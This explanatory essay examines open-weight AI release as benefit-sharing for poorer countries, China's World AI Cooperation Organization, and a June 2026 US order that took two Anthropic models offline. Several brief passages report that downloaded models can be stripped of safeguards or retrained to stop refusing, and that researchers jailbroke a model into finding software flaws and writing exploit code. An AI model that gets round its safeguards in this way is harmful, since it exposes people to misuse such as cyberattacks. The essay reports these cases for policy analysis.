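# Open-weight AI release as a form of international benefit-sharing

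## What open-weight release transfers and the two arguments about it

Open-weight release means publishing an AI model's trained parameters, or "weights", so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. The leading American companies mostly sell their best models as an online service and keep the weights private. Many Chinese companies publish theirs, and since 2025 the strongest downloadable models have come from Chinese laboratories, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

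Some governments, companies and UN officials now describe these releases as a way to share AI with poorer countries. They have in mind recipient states, which get their AI from abroad and do not develop frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) themselves. These states can download an open-weight model for free without signing a treaty or contract or making any promises. Others who also want to share AI object to this because they would like to offer access in exchange for safety commitments, and they cannot do that with a model that is already available to everyone.

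### What a download contains

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. During training, the developer repeatedly runs huge amounts of text through the model, measures its errors and nudges the weights to reduce those errors. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference. Each answer costs a tiny fraction of what training did, but inference always requires computing hardware.

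Whoever has the weights can copy them, study them, pass them on and run them on their own machines or in a rented data centre. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data, for instance to make it better at a minority language or at taking medical notes. A health ministry could do all this on its own servers without sending patients' records to a foreign company. However, the ministry usually does not get the training data or the training code, so it can alter the finished model but cannot rebuild it or check what went into it. For that reason, most downloadable models do not meet the stricter standard for open-source AI.

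With an API (application programming interface), the customer's software sends requests to the provider's computers, which run the model and return the answers, so the weights never leave the provider. The provider can therefore log what customers ask, cap their use, refuse whole countries or shut down the service. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) reports that in January 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all declined to serve Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria. Governments can also restrict customers' access through the provider. According to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, a US order in June 2026 took two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide for 18 days.

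The provider's control also protects people, because a company that hosts its own model can filter harmful requests and fix a problem for every user at once. Someone who downloads a model can delete the filter or train the model to stop refusing. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a dangerous model down, which stops many casual users but does not remove the copies people have already saved. However, users can also probe and bypass hosted safeguards, and hosting exposes customers' prompts to the provider, as Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical model of release decisions.

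### What stays behind

Permission to use a model doesn't guarantee the ability to use it. *Beyond Release* (2025) breaks that ability down into resources, technical usability and utility. One resource is computing power. Downloadable models have no up-front price, but Dennis and colleagues note that running and building on them can still take a considerable amount of it. Users first need electricity and an internet connection, and in 2023 only 37% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa were online.

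Somebody also has to install, secure and adapt the model. People with those skills are scarce, and they move abroad. Reportedly, only one in five AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022. Model weights also normally come without technical support or the customer queries that providers of hosted services use to improve their models. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) warns that when many organisations each run their own copy, these data can end up scattered among them, where nobody can use them to improve the model.

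Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, accepts that a country can keep a weight file forever, but argues that it still depends on getting the next release. That release may not arrive. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe a Chinese policy now taking shape under which frontier capabilities would face a security review and the most sensitive models would stay inside China.

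Commey's model was built to compare attackers with defenders, but it can also give a rough estimate of how much these gaps matter to a ministry. Suppose a group without access to a model would find an adequate substitute at a random time, with a constant chance per year. At the rate Commey assumes for the slower group, 0.70 a year, the average wait is 1/0.70 years, or about 17 months. If someone publishes the weights and the group can use them at once, it saves all 17 months. If the group instead needs two years to find hardware and staff, it gets the capability by whichever route is quicker, and the average wait is (1 − e^(−0.70 × 2))/0.70 years, or about 13 months. Publication then saves only about four months. Nobody has measured the rate, but the calculation shows how much the benefit of publication depends on having hardware and staff.

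### Where open models fit in benefit-sharing

The vocabulary in this debate usually comes from a report that Dennis and colleagues wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. They define benefit-sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or broader social benefits, and they find three motives behind calls for it.

One motive for sharing the benefits of AI is economic growth and development in low- and middle-income countries. Another is technological self-determination, a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs and without undue outside control. The third is geopolitical, since a leading AI state may share to win partners, gain markets, ease a race between rivals, or persuade other countries to adopt safety standards.

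They also distinguish three routes:

- sharing the resources that go into AI, such as computing power, data, trained people and knowledge of training methods;
- sharing access to finished systems, through applications, APIs or open models;
- sharing money, for example a part of AI companies' profits or of the taxes on them.

Dennis and colleagues place open models in the access route and treat them mainly as a way to lower costs. In January 2025, ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere, and a year's subscription came to at least 20% of average annual income in low-income countries. The label "access" somewhat understates what open weights offer, because a developer who fine-tunes a downloaded model is building on it, which makes it look more like a shared resource.

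Open release serves the three motives unevenly. It helps growth to the extent that people can run the models. It best serves self-determination, because Dennis and colleagues worry that a leading state could break its promises and leave recipients more exposed than before, and a state cannot take back weights that others have already downloaded. Its value for the geopolitical motive depends on the aim. Free models may well win users and goodwill, but they are poorly suited to making access conditional on safety rules. A good part of the dispute over open weights is about which motive should come first.

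### The argument for open release

The most prominent advocate of open release is China's president. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, urged countries to encourage open source and described China as a provider of "international public goods relating to AI", a day after 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. At the same event, UN Secretary-General Guterres (2026), in *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*, called for "open models countries can adapt", as well as affordable computing power and training. In an industry letter, Microsoft (2026) defends open weights as protection against being locked into one supplier, though the letter focuses on American prosperity rather than poorer states. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues on security grounds that closing access on its own pushes the danger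 into places that are harder to see and govern.

As an argument about benefit-sharing, the case runs as follows.

1. Release reaches everyone. Anybody with a connection can fetch the file, including people in countries that an American company will not serve.
2. It needs no negotiation. A small state with few diplomats and nothing to trade gets the same model as a large one.
3. The giver cannot withdraw it. A trade dispute or a change of government leaves the copies where they are.
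4. It requires no trust in the giver, since the recipient runs the model on its own machines and can test it there.
5. People in countries that do not build advanced AI are entitled to share in its benefits.

If all of this holds, open release looks like the fairest way to share AI. The rest of the argument would prove little without the claim about entitlement, though advocates seldom spell it out. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) defends that claim at length, on grounds that include human rights, the luck of where a person is born, and every invention's debt to a worldwide stock of knowledge. It argues that everyone has a claim to benefit *materially*, not just to have the opportunity to benefit. A published model that a clinic cannot afford to run provides only the opportunity. The paper accordingly lists model release as one approach among several,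 alongside free services, provision by states and coordinated global action.

The claim about trust also needs qualifying because people who build on a downloaded model inherit its flaws, including weaknesses that attackers can exploit. More outsiders can look for such flaws in an open model than in a closed one, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this does not guarantee they will find them.

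### The argument for negotiated access

The opposing view comes mostly from people who design international agreements. The essay *Sharing the AI Windfall* (2024) suggests that the US government could offer money or monitored access to private cutting-edge models to secure agreements on AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a US-led project that would give participating states API access, and observes that many international agreements look like "deals". *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals that use trade and shared benefits to attract signatories. Some companies want limits for their own reasons. According to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, which opposes such limits, OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for licensing of developers and export controls on frontier models.

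These proposals depend on having something to withhold, so they imply an argument against open release, though not all of them set out to make one.

1. Many states will accept costly safety commitments only if they get something in return.
2. Open release cannot exclude those who refuse the commitments. They download the same file as everybody else.
3. It cannot carry enforceable conditions. A licence can forbid misuse, but the publisher cannot see what happens on someone else's computer.
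4. Nobody can recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous or if a recipient breaks its word.
5. The commitments that a bargain would have secured are worth more than the access that people lose while the model stays closed.

On this view, leading states should offer their strongest models through channels they control, to countries that accept the terms. This argument depends on such an agreement being achievable. If states held a model back and then failed to reach an agreement, poorer countries would have neither the model nor the safety the agreement was meant to provide.

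ICT4Peace (2026), which proposes binding rules only for extreme risks, takes a position between the two. It argues that such rules will not attract broad support unless access is part of the same bargain, and its access commitments include help with adapting open models. Nobody can attach conditions to a model after publishing it, but a state could still make promises about help, hardware or its next release as part of that bargain.

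### Which premises the evidence can test

Both sides agree that a developer cannot take back published weights, which the advocate describes as "cannot withdraw" and the critic as "cannot recall". Even Microsoft concedes in its letter that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". Actual releases can show whether this holds in practice for a country that needs updates, hardware and later versions.

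The other factual premises can also be tested. Whether release reaches everyone depends on who runs the models and at what cost. Licence terms, chip purchases and cloud contracts may bring back the negotiation that free release was supposed to avoid. The argument about enforceable conditions should be judged by the conditions that negotiated deals have actually enforced, since a logging duty offers little advantage if nobody checks compliance. Historical cases can also show whether states have accepted restraint in return for technology.

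How much withholding an AI model excludes a group depends on how soon the group would find a substitute. In Commey's model, if q is the full value of a capability to a group and λ is the yearly rate at which it would find a substitute anyway, release adds q·e^(−λt) to what the group can be expected to have after t years. With Commey's assumed rates, release adds about half of the full value after one year for the slower group (λ = 0.70) and 39% for the faster one (λ = 0.95). For people with no other route to the capability, it adds nearly the full value. Withholding therefore works best on those with the fewest alternatives, and among states these are likely to be the poorest. Commey finds that each of the four policies modeled, from controlled access to almost unrestricted release, comes out best under some assumptions, and does not conclude that release is better.

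Case studies can't settle whether losing leverage over poorer states is bad. Dennis and colleagues observe that people who care about self-determination see the power to pressure recipients as a defect, while people with certain geopolitical aims may see it as an advantage. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) are suspicious of the word "sharing", which they think may mirror dependency, and they compare the practice to foreign aid as a form of rivalry for influence. Someone with their concerns has good reason to favor a gift that leaves the giver no hold over the recipient.

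A person could share that suspicion and still want some of the leverage to remain. The same threat that makes a government guard a dangerous model properly could also make it change its vote at the UN, and the recipient can't accept one use of the threat without the other. But the recipient has an interest in safety too. Dennis and colleagues warn that harm from misuse would cross borders and could fall hardest on low- and middle-income countries, which have fewer resources to deal with it. How much of that risk a country should take for the sake of independence, and who should decide, are questions of value.

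## China's open models and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China's government now presents the country's downloadable AI models as help for poorer countries and has founded an international body to accompany this offer. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026.

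### What the members signed

The agreement creates WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Its stated aim is to develop AI in "a beneficial, safe and fair direction". WAICO is outside the UN system, as Caixin's *世界人工智能合作组织在上海成立 29个创始成员国签署协定* (2026) notes, although UN Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, counts 10 African and 12 Asian countries among the founders, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela.

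Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November the foreign ministry put the number of founding members at 38, 曹 and 孙 report for the state news agency Xinhua in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). Signing is a light commitment, though. China became the first member to ratify the agreement when its legislature approved it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), and its officials were still discussing preparations to get the organisation running.

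*总部设上海，世界人工智能合作组织未来将鼓励共建开源生态* (2026), from the technology site IT之家 (IT Home), relays a state television report on the plans of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). WAICO's priority will be to help members build their ability to use AI through training, technical cooperation and joint research. It will also match countries that need something with countries that can supply it, encourage members to build open-source projects together, and support the UN's role in governing AI.

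The television report cited unnamed "relevant parties" as saying that joining will not affect a country's cooperation with anyone else or place unnecessary constraints on its AI development. A government could presumably sign in Shanghai and still buy its AI from American companies. This assurance to journalists may be looser than the treaty's wording, and "unnecessary" leaves room for limits that members later decide they need. Still, neither this report nor the foreign ministry's account mentions any duty to test models, report accidents or keep dangerous systems from spreading.

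The day after the signing, China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, published a more practical action plan. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) lists its eight headings: data, computing power, open-source sharing, applications, training, standards, safety governance and AI for the common good. Under the open-source heading, the agency encourages countries to build international developer communities together, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The plan does not name WAICO, but Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China’s Global South AI push* (2026) calls it "unmistakably the new body's to-do list". Safety is therefore on the agenda as an area for cooperation, rather than as a condition a country must meet before it gets a model.

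Cheung and Wang describe model access as WAICO's main provision and compare the organisation with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up a decade earlier to lend to developing countries. But a bank can refuse a loan to a non-member, whereas anyone can download the Chinese models, whether or not their country joins WAICO. Membership therefore has to offer something else, such as training or a place in the projects that WAICO arranges.

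### What Xi, Guterres and Lin said

Xi encouraged open source in general terms at the Shanghai conference, but he did not promise to release any particular model or that Chinese companies would keep publishing theirs. He instead pledged that over five years China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars (an average of 1,000 a year), set up application centres with bodies such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and enable 30 countries to use its AI weather-warning system.

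Guterres was warmer about the models themselves, calling China's open-source strategy "an enormous global success". In the same speech, he said that a third of humanity is still offline and that he would soon present recommendations for a Global Fund for AI to help developing countries build capacity. He also called for common approaches to testing, risk assessment and responsibility. He wants both open models and shared safety standards, and does not make either a condition for the other.

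Justin Yifu Lin, a Peking University economist and former chief economist of the World Bank, makes the fullest economic argument. In an interview described in 王 (2026), *open-weight AI could give the Global South a second chance*, Lin contrasts an American route to advanced AI, which needs huge amounts of capital and chips, with a Chinese route that relies more on software and talent. Because Chinese companies publish their weights, he argues, other countries can use the technology to raise productivity without paying for its development. Latecomers may even have an advantage, because a country entering a new industry has no old equipment or habits to replace and can start with the latest methods.

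Lin argues that open weights remove only one barrier to growth, however. He says countries gain most when they apply AI in industries that suit the labour, skills and capital they already have. Each country "has to do that by itself", with local people who can turn a general model into a useful product. According to the same article, lower-middle- and low-income economies had only about 5% of the world's capacity in data centres that rent out space in June 2025.

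### The open-source zone that BRICS did not adopt

China has also taken the offer to BRICS, the group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. At the group's summit in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September 2026, Xi proposed a BRICS open-source zone for AI. He linked it to cooperation on research, open models, supply chains and training.

AIthropology Lab's *开放不等于共享* (2026) explains that the members' joint New Delhi Declaration did not make the open-source zone a joint project. The members agreed to make AI resources more accessible, promote safe, reliable and inclusive technology, cooperate more on research, and carry out an earlier leaders' statement on AI governance. These agreements are compatible with an open-source zone but don't commit India or Brazil to joining one.

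According to 王, China announced five AI initiatives the day after Xi's summit speech, including a pledge to "take the lead" in establishing a BRICS open-source community. China can start the community without waiting for other members, and it will be well placed to promote the idea when it takes over the BRICS chair in 2027. India may be harder to win over. It was not among WAICO's 29 original founders or the eight countries that signed at the end of July, and it hosted its own AI summit earlier in 2026. AIthropology Lab sees China and India cooperating in overlapping forums while competing to shape the rules.

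The declaration also warned that AI datasets and models can appropriate or misrepresent the knowledge, heritage and values of under-represented groups, a concern that applies as much to a free Chinese model as to an American one.

### How far the models have spread

Downloads of Chinese open models overtook downloads of American ones for the first time in 2025, according to Cheung and Wang, citing research by RAND and reporting in MIT Technology Review. The other common measure is the number of derivatives, which are new models made by modifying an existing one. A US congressional commission reported in March 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen model family had more than 100,000 derivatives on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the most of any family. By September the figure was above 151,000, according to 王. If both counts used the same method, the number grew by about half in six months.

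These download counts don't show how many people use the models. An automated test that fetches the same model every night can add 365 downloads in a year without adding a single user. A ministry might download a model once and use it to serve a million people. Many people who download a model try it briefly and never open it again, while others use Chinese models through an app or an API without downloading anything.

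Derivatives are somewhat better evidence because making one takes some work, though the work may be small. People commonly upload compressed copies that fit on cheaper computers, or several versions of one experiment, and each can count as a separate model. Neither measure counts how many hospitals, schools or businesses got something useful out of Qwen.

There is even less evidence by region. Cheung and Wang describe uptake in Africa and Latin America as quick but give no figures. Microsoft's data, which 王 cites, put the share of working-age people using generative AI in the second half of 2025 at 24.7% in the Global North and 14.1% in the Global South, but those figures cover every kind of model. Closed services also reach developing countries. In mid-2025, middle-income countries accounted for more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic. So a rise in AI use in Brazil or Indonesia doesn't by itself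 show that open weights caused it. The available figures support the claim that developers around the world choose Chinese models in large numbers, but they don't yet show how much of the benefit reaches poor countries.

### Why China gives its models away

Cheung and Wang put a shortage of computing power first among China's motives for releasing open models. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. In 2025, AI spending by America's four biggest technology companies came to $350 billion or more, against less than $40 billion at comparable Chinese companies. A laboratory that can run fewer experiments has good reason to publish its model, because outside developers will then find its faults, write tools for it and test improvements at their own expense,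 and the laboratory can use whatever they share.

Open weights also help China's chipmakers. Most AI software was written for chips from Nvidia, the American market leader, which protects Nvidia almost as much as the quality of its hardware does. If a model's weights are public, engineers at a Chinese chip company can adjust their own products to run it well without a deal with the model's developer. Chinese chipmakers are still far behind, however. Liang estimates that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, and Chinese factories cannot make enough of them.

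A US rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences for exporting the weights of advanced closed models, but it did not cover published weights, and the government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect. The US can restrict chip sales to China, but it has had no comparable way to stop Chinese model weights from reaching the rest of the world.

China's State Council encourages open release, and its *Opinions of the State Council* (2025) made a flourishing open-source ecosystem part of the country's ten-year plan for AI. Companies also have their own reasons. Li Zixuan, a product director at the Chinese AI company Zhipu, said that in the American market "people just don't accept your API", so a Chinese company has to let customers run the model themselves. Other companies keep their best models private. ByteDance has not opened its Doubao models, and Alibaba sells Qwen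 3 Max only as a service. Chinese companies therefore release models openly when it suits them, and they might stop if their interests change.

Foreign observers worry most about China's motive of gaining influence abroad. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the Shanghai conference, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China describes the popularity of Chinese open models as a rare chance to make other countries depend on the Chinese "stack", the chips, software and services around a model. She sees WAICO as a way to move developing countries onto it. Zheng (2026), in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, likewise treats "open source" and "inclusive AI" as part of Beijing's case for its own vision of global governance.

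### Whether standards travel with the models

Some Chinese scholars make the same point approvingly. Zhang Huibin, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, argued in a June 2026 article with Xu Lei that countries that receive powerful open models as a public good will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". He calls this "using technology to carry rules", as translated by Cheung and Wang, who quote the article. Zhang considers it more persuasive and longer-lasting than exporting rules alone.

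Even if he is right, the gift comes with almost no conditions in the ordinary sense of things a recipient must do to get or keep the model. Users accept a licence, and some licences are stricter than others, but India can download the same Qwen file as Pakistan, a WAICO founder.

The process Zhang describes works through convenience. Suppose a health ministry builds a records assistant on a Chinese model. Its engineers learn the developer's formats and testing tools, and its data centre buys hardware that runs the model well. When officials later write rules for buying AI, they may well copy a standard their system already meets. Each step is voluntary, but it makes changing suppliers more expensive.

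This is plausible, but so far it is a prediction. Cheung and Wang name no country that has changed a law or a technical standard after adopting a Chinese model. The weights alone may not have this effect, because developers who haven't customised a model heavily can often switch to another easily. Most open models, whether Chinese or American, run on the same free software and the same Nvidia chips. The effect would be stronger if the model came with Chinese chips, cloud contracts, training courses and technical standards. China's action plan covers computing power, training and standards as well as open source.

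A model can also spread values, because its training data and its developer's choices affect what it knows and how it answers. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, gives the example of Taiwan, which is developing its own language model to depend less on Chinese models and training data. The model uses Taiwanese government data, the languages of Taiwan's ethnic minorities and traditional Chinese characters. Most poorer countries couldn't easily afford to do this, although fine-tuning a downloaded model may give them some of the same benefits.

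AIthropology Lab proposes measuring independence by whether a country can leave a piece of infrastructure without losing what it has built on top of it. A ministry that has fine-tuned a Chinese open-weight model can repeat the work on a different model and check the result if it has stored its own training examples and tests. If it has only the modified model, it must start again. The recipient therefore has some control over how dependent it becomes, provided it has the staff to plan for this early.

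### Why the motives may not matter to recipients

A recipient could accept all of the preceding points and still be glad to take the models. A clinic that uses Qwen to translate leaflets gets the same translation whether Alibaba released the model out of kindness or to attract cloud customers. If people are entitled to benefit materially from AI, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue, then a release should be judged by how much benefit reaches them. Lin similarly says that China's approach is "not only good for China". Most countries have no frontier laboratories, and Costigan suspects that China's offers carry more weight with their leaders than with policymakers in Washington.

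Self-interest may even make the supply of open models steadier, because a government that needs foreign developers to improve its models has a reason to keep publishing them. A government that gives purely out of generosity can lose interest or cut its aid budget.

This reply works well for models that are already out, but the motives matter for future ones because they indicate when China might stop releasing them. Schaefer suggests it might stop because larger models cost more to train, which makes it tempting to charge for them, or because more capable models are riskier to release. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, also writing for DigiChina, notes media reports that China may restrict foreign access to some open models. She can't tell whether the discussion comes from concern about safety or fear of losing know-how.

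China's motives also help to explain why its open models come without the computing power that recipients need to run them. A country that publishes models because it is short of computing power is badly placed to give computing power away. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the very large open model Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it, as AIthropology Lab points out. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing such models does little to endanger China's security, since most people lack the computing power to run them at a threatening scale. But a country that cannot run a model at a threatening scale may also be unable to run it at a very useful one, in which case the release is safe partly because it gives that country little.

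### Sharing without safety commitments

WAICO's growth from 29 members to 38 in four months shows that governments will readily join an arrangement for sharing AI when it seems to demand very little on safety. The same governments might have joined a stricter arrangement, but nobody offered them one in Shanghai. The membership count also doesn't measure demand for open models, because non-members can get them too. Schaefer wants to see a broader range of countries join before she concludes that WAICO is gaining real traction.

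The arrangement leaves safety to the developer and the Chinese government. If recipients promise nothing and nobody can recall the weights, the last dependable chance to stop a dangerous model comes before publication. Schaefer expects China to demand more testing of models before release and to set stricter rules on what companies may publish. In July, Xi warned against "loss of control", which Arcesati believes is the first time he has publicly raised that risk about AI in particular.

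Stricter checks in China could also protect people in Tanzania if Beijing worries about the same dangers they do, but it may not. Arcesati points out that "control" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control or a preference for domestic technology, as well as to keeping machines under human control. A model could pass a review in Beijing and still be easy to misuse for fraud in Swahili, and Beijing could hold back a harmless model for commercial reasons. WAICO would be a natural place for other countries to ask for a say in those reviews, but its founders' announced priorities do not include giving them one.

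## The June 2026 US order on Anthropic's models and the value of access that cannot be revoked

Advocates of open release say one advantage is that nobody can take back a downloaded model. Their best example of access that can be revoked came in June 2026, when a US government order to Anthropic led to an 18-day worldwide shutdown of two leading AI models.

### From the order to the return of access

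Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that lets vetted organisations search their systems for security holes. A week before the launch, the company added about 150 institutions in 15 countries to the programme, according to Herald Business.

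At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. He ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, wherever that person lived, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement would last "until further notice", as Bloomberg reported in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

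The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, but it did not require the company to cut off Americans. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company switched both models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

Lutnick gave no reason. That evening, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company understood that the government had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, that is, to bypass its safeguards. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objects that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could do the same.

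There are other accounts of what prompted the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration complained Anthropic had not taken Amazon's warning seriously. Nam (2026), in *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*, relays a report that a group linked to China had gained access to the model. Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*, writes that officials had also considered export controls some weeks earlier, over a South Korean telecommunications company's access to Mythos, but held off when Anthropic revoked that access. Outsiders can't tell how much each of these mattered, so foreign customers can't work out what would prompt another order.

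Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, which he reserved the right to change "at any time". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 returned at first only for some US organisations. In early July, India was still waiting for access to Mythos 5. Gupta (2026), in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*, described the model as still under export restrictions, while Anthropic said that the controls on both models had ended and that it was working with the government to readmit foreign partners.

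To get this far, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also promised the US government earlier access to new models for testing, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks and computing power for joint research. So the power to withhold a model did produce safety commitments, and because Anthropic hosts the model, its new filter protected every user at once. But these were a developer's promises to the US government, so they are a poor guide to what recipient states would accept in return for access.

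### How governments responded

The practical damage was probably small. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*), but the model had been out for only three days, hardly long enough for a hospital to depend on it. Governments were reacting mostly to what a later order might do.

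India's government looked for substitutes while it kept asking for Mythos. The IT ministry sped up work on domestic frontier models and began testing critical code with other models, which its top official, S. Krishnan, described as 60–70% as capable. The government also asked NITI Aayog, its policy institute, to look for gaps in the national AI strategy, according to Free Press Journal's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*, which cites the Economic Times. India had already chosen 12 companies to build its own models, as Outlook Business notes, so the order accelerated an existing policy.

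Some commentators in India went further than the government, proposing a fund of ₹500 billion (about $5 billion) a year and wider use of Chinese models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. Indian companies were also considering open-weight models such as Qwen and GLM-5.2. Gupta reports that companies that switch are unlikely to return soon, because they would have to repeat their performance tests, training and regulatory certification. American suppliers could therefore lose customers for years because of an 18-day ban.

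South Korea drew closer to Anthropic while the ban was in force. Samsung Electronics, the national internet security agency and other Korean members of Glasswing had credentials for Mythos but had not begun to use it actively, Herald Business reports. The government's National Security Office led the response. On 18 June, the science ministry signed a memorandum with Anthropic on AI safety and cybersecurity, according to OraCore's *South Korea and Anthropic deepen AI safety ties*. Korea's strength in chip manufacturing gives it bargaining power that few other countries can match, and Lim Jong-in, a cybersecurity professor, told Nam that Korea should use this strength to secure access.

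Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said "It is never a good idea to have one option" (Gillies and Ma, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, 2026). His government had gained access to Mythos only that month. Canada launched its new AI strategy, which includes a "sovereign AI foundation", on 4 June (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Securing Canada’s Global AI Advantage*, 2026), eight days before Lutnick's letter, so the strategy was not a response to the order. The Canadian developer Cohere said that many governments outside the US and China had approached it, according to BetaKit's *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*. Cohere markets itself as the alternative to American suppliers, so it had good reason to publicise this.

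The best-documented African reactions to the order are commentary. Yasmine Abdillahi writes for the Atlantic Council that African governments learned of it from the news. Between January 2025 and the order, Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya had all published draft policies that named dependence on large American firms as a weakness, according to Developments Today's *A sovereignty push is colliding with infrastructure reality*. Abdillahi wants African states to negotiate over access as a bloc, because building their own capacity could take five to ten years. A commentary on ICTworks describes revocable access as "a subscription with a kill switch". It adds that African countries have about 18% of the world's people and less than 1% of its data-centre capacity, which means many of them would struggle to run even a model that nobody could revoke.

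### Control without capacity

South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026 because officials had used AI tools that made up some of the citations. *The illusion of African AI sovereignty* (Moloto, 2026) connects the scandal with a risk of technological subjugation. Irrevocable access to a model would not have prevented the false citations, because a downloaded model can invent them as easily as a hosted one. The ministry needed someone to check the references before it published the draft.

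*The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty* (Jili, 2026) raises the same issue about Anthropic's model, linking access to frontier AI with the capacity of institutions. Bulelani Jili, who teaches at Georgetown University, explains his reasons more fully in an earlier article on Kenya, *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* (2026). It argues that government projects meant to reduce dependence create a new form of it, because they rely on foreign infrastructure, money and expertise. Training programmes also place global technology firms inside public institutions and prepare workers for the lower-paid end of the industry.

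On this view, access to a model does not give a country sovereignty. Jili also doubts that skills are enough unless the country owns platforms, controls data and can enter more valuable industries. Neither an API nor a free download comes close to meeting that standard, but it is demanding, and a government might reasonably settle for less.

The lawyer Andrii Paziuk offers a more modest test in an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Paziuk on Sovereignty as Retained Capability* (2026). He points out that a state may keep formal authority over a public service and still be unable to understand the systems behind it, govern changes to them, reconstruct decisions or correct errors. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to sort claims. If it runs downloaded weights, nobody abroad can change the model, and the office can keep a full record of inputs and outputs. It still needs staff who can work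 out why a claim failed. Without them, it may have better practical control with a hosted model and a good support contract than with a downloaded copy that nobody maintains.

### Three ways to obtain a foreign model

A third option, between an API and a download, is for the supplier to install a closed model in a data centre on the recipient's territory, under a contract that leaves the supplier in control of the weights. The table compares the three options.

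| | API on the supplier's servers | Closed foreign model on a domestic cloud | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can cut it off | The supplier or its government | The supplier, its government through pressure on the company, or the local host | Nobody can recall the file, but whoever controls the hardware can stop it from running |
| Who sees the data | The supplier | The local host, and the supplier if the contract lets it monitor use | The recipient, and possibly the operator of any data centre it rents |
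| Who fixes faults | The supplier, for all users at once | The supplier, if it keeps sending updates | The recipient, or outside developers whose fixes it installs |
| Who pays for hardware | The supplier, which recovers the cost through fees | The local host or the recipient, depending on the contract | The recipient |
| How current the model is | The newest version that the supplier and its government allow | The newest version that the contract covers | The newest version that a developer has published |

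Hosting a model on a domestic cloud protects privacy more than it protects continued access. Abdillahi explains that US export controls generally apply to the technology and the company, regardless of where the server is. A broad enough order to an American company could therefore cover a model running in Nairobi, and a local host that kept it running might break both its contract and US law.

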